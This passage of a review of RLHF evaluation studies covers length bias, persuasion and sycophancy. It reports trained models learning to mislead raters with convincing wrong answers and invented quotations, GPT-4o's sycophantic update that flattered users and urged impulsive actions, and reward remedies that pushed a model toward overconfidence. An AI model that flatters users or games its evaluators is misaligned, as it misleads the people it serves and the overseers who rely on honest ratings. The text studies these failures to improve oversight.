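Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage deliberately. They argued that a person in a hurry can't check a long text, and that the judges in earlier studies of the same task hadn't seen all of it either. They added that many training tools shorten their inputs, that developers with less computing power may have to accept this limit, and that nobody had instructed the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. The critics answered that the judges in those earlier studies had other help, such as debates between models and a tool that verified quotations, and that the paper never mentions withholding the passage.

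The reply would be more convincing if the reward model had had about as much information as a rater. The raters had the passage, even if they couldn't finish it in three minutes, but the reward model didn't. The passage results therefore show what can happen when the training reward doesn't take the relevant facts into account, and they are a poor guide to the size of the effect when it does. This happens, for example, when a rater judges a summary of a document she hasn't opened. The objection applies less to the programming result, because the reward came from running the program, but that training involved no ratings.

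It is also unclear whether the results would hold with larger models or longer time limits. A larger model gets more answers right, so it has fewer wrong answers to make convincing, but it may make those more convincing. More time would presumably help people find an invented quotation in a passage, but would help less with a program that fails only in unusual cases. Neither Wen and colleagues nor their critics tested this. Wen and colleagues also suggest testing raters with different levels of ability.

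### Two releases in April 2025

Pursuing approval has also caused problems for commercial developers. On 5 April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, which put it in second place at the time. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released for download. A few days later, Arena's organisers said publicly that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and named style and tone as important factors.

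When the downloadable Maverick joined the leaderboard, it ranked around 32nd. The drop shows that a leaderboard position can depend heavily on tuning that the released model lacks. It doesn't show how much style affected the votes, because the two versions may have differed in other ways, and votes can't establish which version was more accurate.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of sycophancy, which means flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of merit. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company wrote that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

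The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

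This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, because the warning came from people's considered impressions while the click counts were favourable. It is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. OpenAI didn't report an experiment that isolated the thumbs-up reward, and Chandna and colleagues distinguish user feedback from paid annotators' comparisons. A user rating a reply to her own message may be reacting to being praised, while an annotator reads praise meant for someone else.

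### Does persuasion have to cost accuracy?

An answer can be both convincing and accurate. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 paper by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, describes conversations in which a language model argued people out of false beliefs. Persuasion is a problem when it works as well for wrong answers as for right ones.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants read facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 67–76% of the time. Some also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length.

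People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone (p = .03). The effect was slightly weaker and not statistically significant for persuasive explanations (p = .09), and weaker still for extremely persuasive ones. People also took longer to decide after reading the extreme version. The exaggerated language may have made them suspicious.

The explanations didn't detectably change how often people were right. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. An equal rise should have improved accuracy a little, since most predictions were right. If GPT-4o is right 70% of the time and people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong, they gain 3.5 points of accuracy and lose 1.5, and the net gain of 2 points would be hard to detect with 80 people in each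 group. Accuracy would stay exactly the same only if reliance on wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as reliance on right ones.

These participants made decisions rather than rating explanations, and they learned after each trial whether they had been right. That feedback, which raters usually lack, gave them a chance to become warier of the model. The explanations still made them less discerning, much as longer explanations raised confidence in both right and wrong answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

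Marusich and colleagues studied explanations that honestly supported the model's prediction. They also cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025), in which deceptive explanations of news changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did. A model that can invent evidence has an advantage in persuading people over one limited to the evidence available, as the results of the passage task suggested.

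In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and measured how far their opinions moved. Additional training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

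This doesn't show that false claims persuade people better than true ones. A model that has to supply as many facts as possible may use the well-supported ones first and then weaker ones. The participants may have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, like the students with little at stake who agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

A rater can discount a cue such as a confident tone or a set of headings without knowing anything about the subject, but when an answer makes more claims, she has to check each one. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, of which 9 are true, and another makes 25, of which 20 are true. The second gives her more than twice as many true claims, but also five times as many false ones and two and a half times as many claims to check.

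## What reduces the influence of surface cues?

A remedy for length bias has to bring verdicts closer to gold labels. Stopping verdicts from tracking length isn't enough, because a rater who tossed a coin would pick the longer answer half the time and so have no length bias. Some of the studies below don't test this and report only shorter answers or higher scores from an automated judge.

### Changing the rating task

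Wu and Aji propose that raters compare two answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, instead of giving one overall verdict. Each criterion gets its own Elo ranking. The idea comes from machine translation, where evaluators often score how well a translation reads separately from how much of the meaning it keeps.

They tried this on the flawed answers from their earlier experiment, and it helped GPT-4.

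| Answer | GPT-4, one overall verdict | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 861 | 794 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 771 | 1018 |

When GPT-4 gave a single overall verdict, it ranked a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, and an answer with major factual errors above one with bad grammar. It reversed both rankings when it judged accuracy alone.

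Crowdworkers didn't get better at telling correct answers from flawed ones when asked about accuracy separately. The gap between a correct answer and one with several minor errors was 59 points in their overall verdicts but 20 in their accuracy verdicts. A separate question about accuracy can't help someone who hasn't found the error. The original interface made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting an overall verdict, but fact-checking a pair of answers takes minutes. Separate scores would still keep a rater's view of the facts apart from her other preferences, as Coyne recommends.

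Wu and Aji advise against relying on crowdworkers. Their experts noticed more errors, but took about two minutes per comparison. Even skilled people with more time miss errors, though. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewed programs in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. They still caught far fewer bugs than OpenAI's models did, partly because they made fewer comments and partly because they didn't know the software libraries involved.

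Practice may be an easier way to reduce the influence of surface cues than expertise. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, unaided crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last. Some of that rise could come from weaker raters dropping out, since the rounds drew on the same pool but not exactly the same people.

Another option is to give raters reference material. When McAleese and colleagues' contractors compared reviews of a program, they agreed with one another more if they could read a description of the known bug. Raters can agree and still be wrong, but the description showed them what a good review should mention, so the extra agreement probably reflected better judgment. This method requires somebody to already know where the error is, so it works for planted bugs and questions with a reference answer, but not for an answer nobody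 has checked.

Developers can also remove the length cue by comparing answers of equal length, although headings and tone remain as cues. But matching lengths removes some of the extra information that makes longer answers better, as Hu and colleagues' comparisons suggested.

A related method balances the data after people have voted. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses length-balanced sampling to train its reward models. Suppose the longer answer won 600 of 1,000 votes. If a developer kept a random 400 of those votes and all 400 votes for the shorter answer, length would no longer predict the winner, so the votes would no longer train the reward model to favour longer answers in general. But if 100 of the 600 votes were mistakes, about 67 of those mistakes would remain in the data, and the model would still learn from them.

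### Critiques and evidence

If raters miss errors because checking takes too much effort, an AI system could do some of the checking. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described the bugs, and ranked several critiques of each altered program. The training was ordinary RLHF, except that most of the rankings were based on a known bug.

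Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone. But CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist or complained about trivial matters. CriticGPT alone did this most, people working alone did it least, and the two together fell in between. Longer critiques were more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one, so a person reading a critique faces much the same problem as a person reading a long answer.

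The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques lowered the rating by a similar amount for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and there was no gold label to show whether the reviewers had found a real fault or been persuaded of a false one. McAleese and colleagues also assume without testing that a model trained on the improved ratings would be better. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases.

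In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared explanations with plain evidence. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation based on those passages, two explanations arguing opposite sides, or both the passages and the single explanation.

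| Help given | Right when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with an explanation, compared with 59% unaided. Explanations were also much quicker to use than passages, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted it.

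The tie between passages and explanations depends on ChatGPT's accuracy, which was 78%. Based on the percentages in the table, the two kinds of help would lead to equal accuracy if ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time, and explanations would be clearly ahead with a more accurate model. But explanations made people worse at judging the cases where ChatGPT was wrong, and catching those cases is the reason to involve a person, even if explanations look like the better choice for today's models overall. Copying ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78%, better than either group. With only 16 people in each group, the smaller differences are uncertain.

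Jain and colleagues reached a similar result with a stronger system. They tested nine forms of help on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least sure. Showing people the search results with selected quotations, but without the AI's reasoning and verdict, raised accuracy from 69.3% when working alone to 73.3%. No other form of help made people significantly more accurate than working alone. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they were 84–86% accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but less accurate than unaided people on the rest.

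The researchers then combined AI and human ratings, using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the verdicts of people with the evidence elsewhere. This was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the combination when people had no evidence. The researchers chose the cut-off for confidence partly because it gave the best results on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the accuracy of both combinations. The people with evidence had also rated later than those without it, and many could have practised in the meantime. In the last round, the combination reached 90.3% with unaided people, and evidence no longer gave a detectable benefit. The results therefore support dividing the work by the AI's confidence more strongly than they support showing people the evidence.

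### Debate, and results from 2026

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Each model is meant to expose weaknesses in the other's case. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations, which they liken to a single-turn debate, reduced people's trust in wrong explanations but did no better than the passages. About 42% of the comments described choosing the more convincing side, which can go wrong when ChatGPT invents facts. For a false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the supporting explanation repeated that he was third, when he was fifth.

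Jain and colleagues also showed people two full AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts. This neither helped when the AI's own verdict was right nor hurt when it was wrong, and the researchers suspect people may have ignored the reports.

Neither experiment let one side reply to the other, so neither tested the part of a debate that should expose a false claim. McAleese and colleagues cite more encouraging earlier experiments, in which people judged debates on questions about stories they hadn't read. Judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In contrast, Wen and colleagues' model argued unopposed on a similar task and misled its raters. An opponent who has read the story may make persuasion useful, but Jain and colleagues note that debate has helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

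*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, had discouraging results. It collected about 35,600 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, AI agents' plans that might be unsafe, and cases of possible deception by a model. Some people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, with a short reason for each. Others worked with Google's Gemini, which split the task into parts and filled in the parts where its confidence was high.

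| | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet alone got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Showing people Sonnet's candidate answers hardly changed their overall accuracy, but they corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. The majority verdict of three people was right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items without help, and on only about 7% with the candidate answers. The correct answer was often on the screen. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the people who picked a listed candidate picked the right one.

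Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. They also couldn't separate the effect of the form of help from that of the model that gave it. And Sonnet couldn't use a search engine while helping people with one set of factual questions, where the candidate answers cut accuracy by 26 points, so better-informed help might have reduced accuracy less. Even so, the pattern matches the two earlier studies. An AI's conclusions make people agree with it more, whether it is right or wrong, and a developer who already has the AI's verdict gains little from a person who repeats it.

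### Correcting scores afterwards

Some developers adjust the results rather than change the judges. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers. The score is the model's average chance of winning, and the unadjusted score depended heavily on length. Against its ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

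Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what each model would have scored if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. Like Arena's style control, their method is a logistic regression:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M + L + D)))

M is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and D adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. L is the effect of length, calculated as

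L = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The tanh function levels off, so an answer one standard deviation longer gets 76% of the maximum effect and an answer two standard deviations longer gets 96%. Each model has its own φ, whereas style control uses one length coefficient for all models. After fitting the regression, the researchers set L to zero and recalculate the probabilities. For example, if M + D is −0.2 and L is 0.5, the model has a 57% chance of winning at the actual lengths and a 45% chance at equal length.

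Developers could also exploit the correction by cutting answers short on prompts their model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and not count them against the model. To prevent this, a mild penalty on large values of φ makes the regression attribute losses to the model's weakness first.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. Across models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Ignoring ties, this means the typical gap between a model's two ranks shrank from nearly four places to just over two among the 38 models compared. The increase in correlation fell slightly short of statistical significance (p = .07).

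A closer match with Arena shows that the automated judge had favoured length in ways that Arena's voters had not. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because Arena's users may go by surface features and miss factual errors, which is why Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard". If GPT-4 Turbo and the voters both overlooked the false leap-year bullet, they would agree and both be wrong. A correlation across 38 models of very different ability also doesn't measure agreement on individual verdicts, since two judges could rank the models identically and still disagree about many pairs of answers.

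This objection applies to any remedy that researchers validate against ordinary votes. Those votes contain the bias the remedy is meant to remove, so a perfect correction should disagree with some of them.

### Changing the reward

Adjusting a leaderboard does not change the models. To stop a model from learning to pad its answers, developers have to change what training rewards, and the simplest way is to penalize length.

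Park and colleagues (2024) did this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. DPO raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, measuring both against the original model's probabilities. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes Park and colleagues' method as adding a length term to the DPO objective.

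The form of the term follows from the usual derivation of DPO. If training is to maximise reward minus α points per token, the loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(β(rW − rL) + α(nW − nL))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and nW and nL are the lengths of the winner and the loser in tokens. For each answer, r is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the original model. The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

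Suppose α is 0.005 and the winner is 300 tokens longer than the loser. Both values of r are zero at the start of training, so the formula gives the winner an 82% probability of being preferred based on length alone. The push towards the winner is proportional to the remaining 18%, compared with 50% in ordinary DPO. If the winner were 300 tokens shorter, the figure would be 82%. The model therefore learns more from winners that are shorter than the losing answer than from winners that are longer.

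*Debiasing Online Preference Learning* compared its own method with this one and with a simple length penalty, and found that the other two shortened answers only to a limited extent.

A second approach is to separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN, a reward model from 2024, produces two scores from the same internal representation of an answer. One is trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and developers discard the length score before reinforcement learning. The remaining score can still be biased, because if longer answers in the data really are better on average, a quality score uncorrelated with length must underrate some of them.

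Later methods allow for this. According to the summary in *CoLD* (2025), a method called Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation also separates the two parts, but then recombines them in proportions that depend on the prompt, so a long answer to a request for a full explanation could still earn credit for its length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.468 between reward and length, the lowest of the methods it compared, and no loss in reasoning or knowledge after training. That correlation is still substantial, and without a gold label for each answer, nobody can tell how much of it exists because longer answers were better.

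*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) presents a reinforcement learning method that rescales the rewards. A standard method doubled the average length of a Qwen model's answers on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the paper's method, the answers grew and then shrank during training, and ended up averaging 1,178 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This is good evidence that a model can win more comparisons without giving longer answers. But the benchmark measures preference, so the gain could come from better content or from some other feature the judge favors.

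Rewards based on checkable answers avoid the problem more directly. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, padding doesn't increase it. But the check has to be thorough. Wen and colleagues' programming model became more accurate when the reward was based on all the official tests, but barely improved when it was based on two easy ones. Length bias can still arise in mathematics when a reward model scores the steps of a solution, a problem that *CoLD* addresses. A program also couldn't verify whether a 400-word explanation of the calendar was good, although it could verify whether 2000 was a leap year.

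### When a correction does harm

Critics of length penalties worry that they remove useful detail, or that training will drop one cue and take up another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on a small Llama model. They used the rule

adjusted reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four copies of the model at each setting.

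| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |
| Correct answers given higher confidence than wrong ones | 72% | 65% |

The length penalty shortened the average answer by 34 tokens, as intended, but the model also got far more trivia questions wrong and sounded slightly more confident. Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Scores on a multiple-choice exam stayed the same, so a developer who had tested only length and exam results would have considered the penalty a success.

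Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as the length penalty shifting the pressure of training from longer answers to more confident ones. The penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and they cite evidence that reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. This is plausible, but stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. The shorter answers may also have left out reasoning or facts that the model needed. The experiment shows that both changes happened together, in one small model with one reward model, but not whether accuracy fell because confidence replaced length or because the answers lost content.

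A published method that adjusts a reward model's scores after training overcorrects in a different way. Across a whole set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest of the five reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and for three of these four, length affected the scores more strongly than before the correction. A correction that is right on average over prompts can evidently be wrong for most of them. When one of the five models was used to pick the highest-scoring answers to school mathematics problems, the correction led to 3.6 points fewer correct solutions.

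Pressure can shift this way only if the cues are connected, and some are. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Telling people they are wrong seems to take more words, so penalizing length could encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change detectably.

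Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a shift to another cue. With five of the 30, including Park and colleagues' length term, a measure of real quality fell in at least one setting. Two of the five come from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't establish whether it will improve the language models trained with it. Two developers could use the same corrected reward model to train different language models and get identical test scores, yet one language model might improve while the other learned a new way to earn reward without improving, because each would write answers that weren't in the test. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof doesn't show how often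 such differences occur. The researchers recommend training at least two language models on the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in what those models write.

Lamparth and colleagues set a strict standard for complete success, since a remedy fails if any irrelevant feature shifts. A developer might gladly accept a slightly more confident model that made fewer mistakes. They have a category for that outcome too, but placing a remedy in it requires checking whether the new model's answers are correct.
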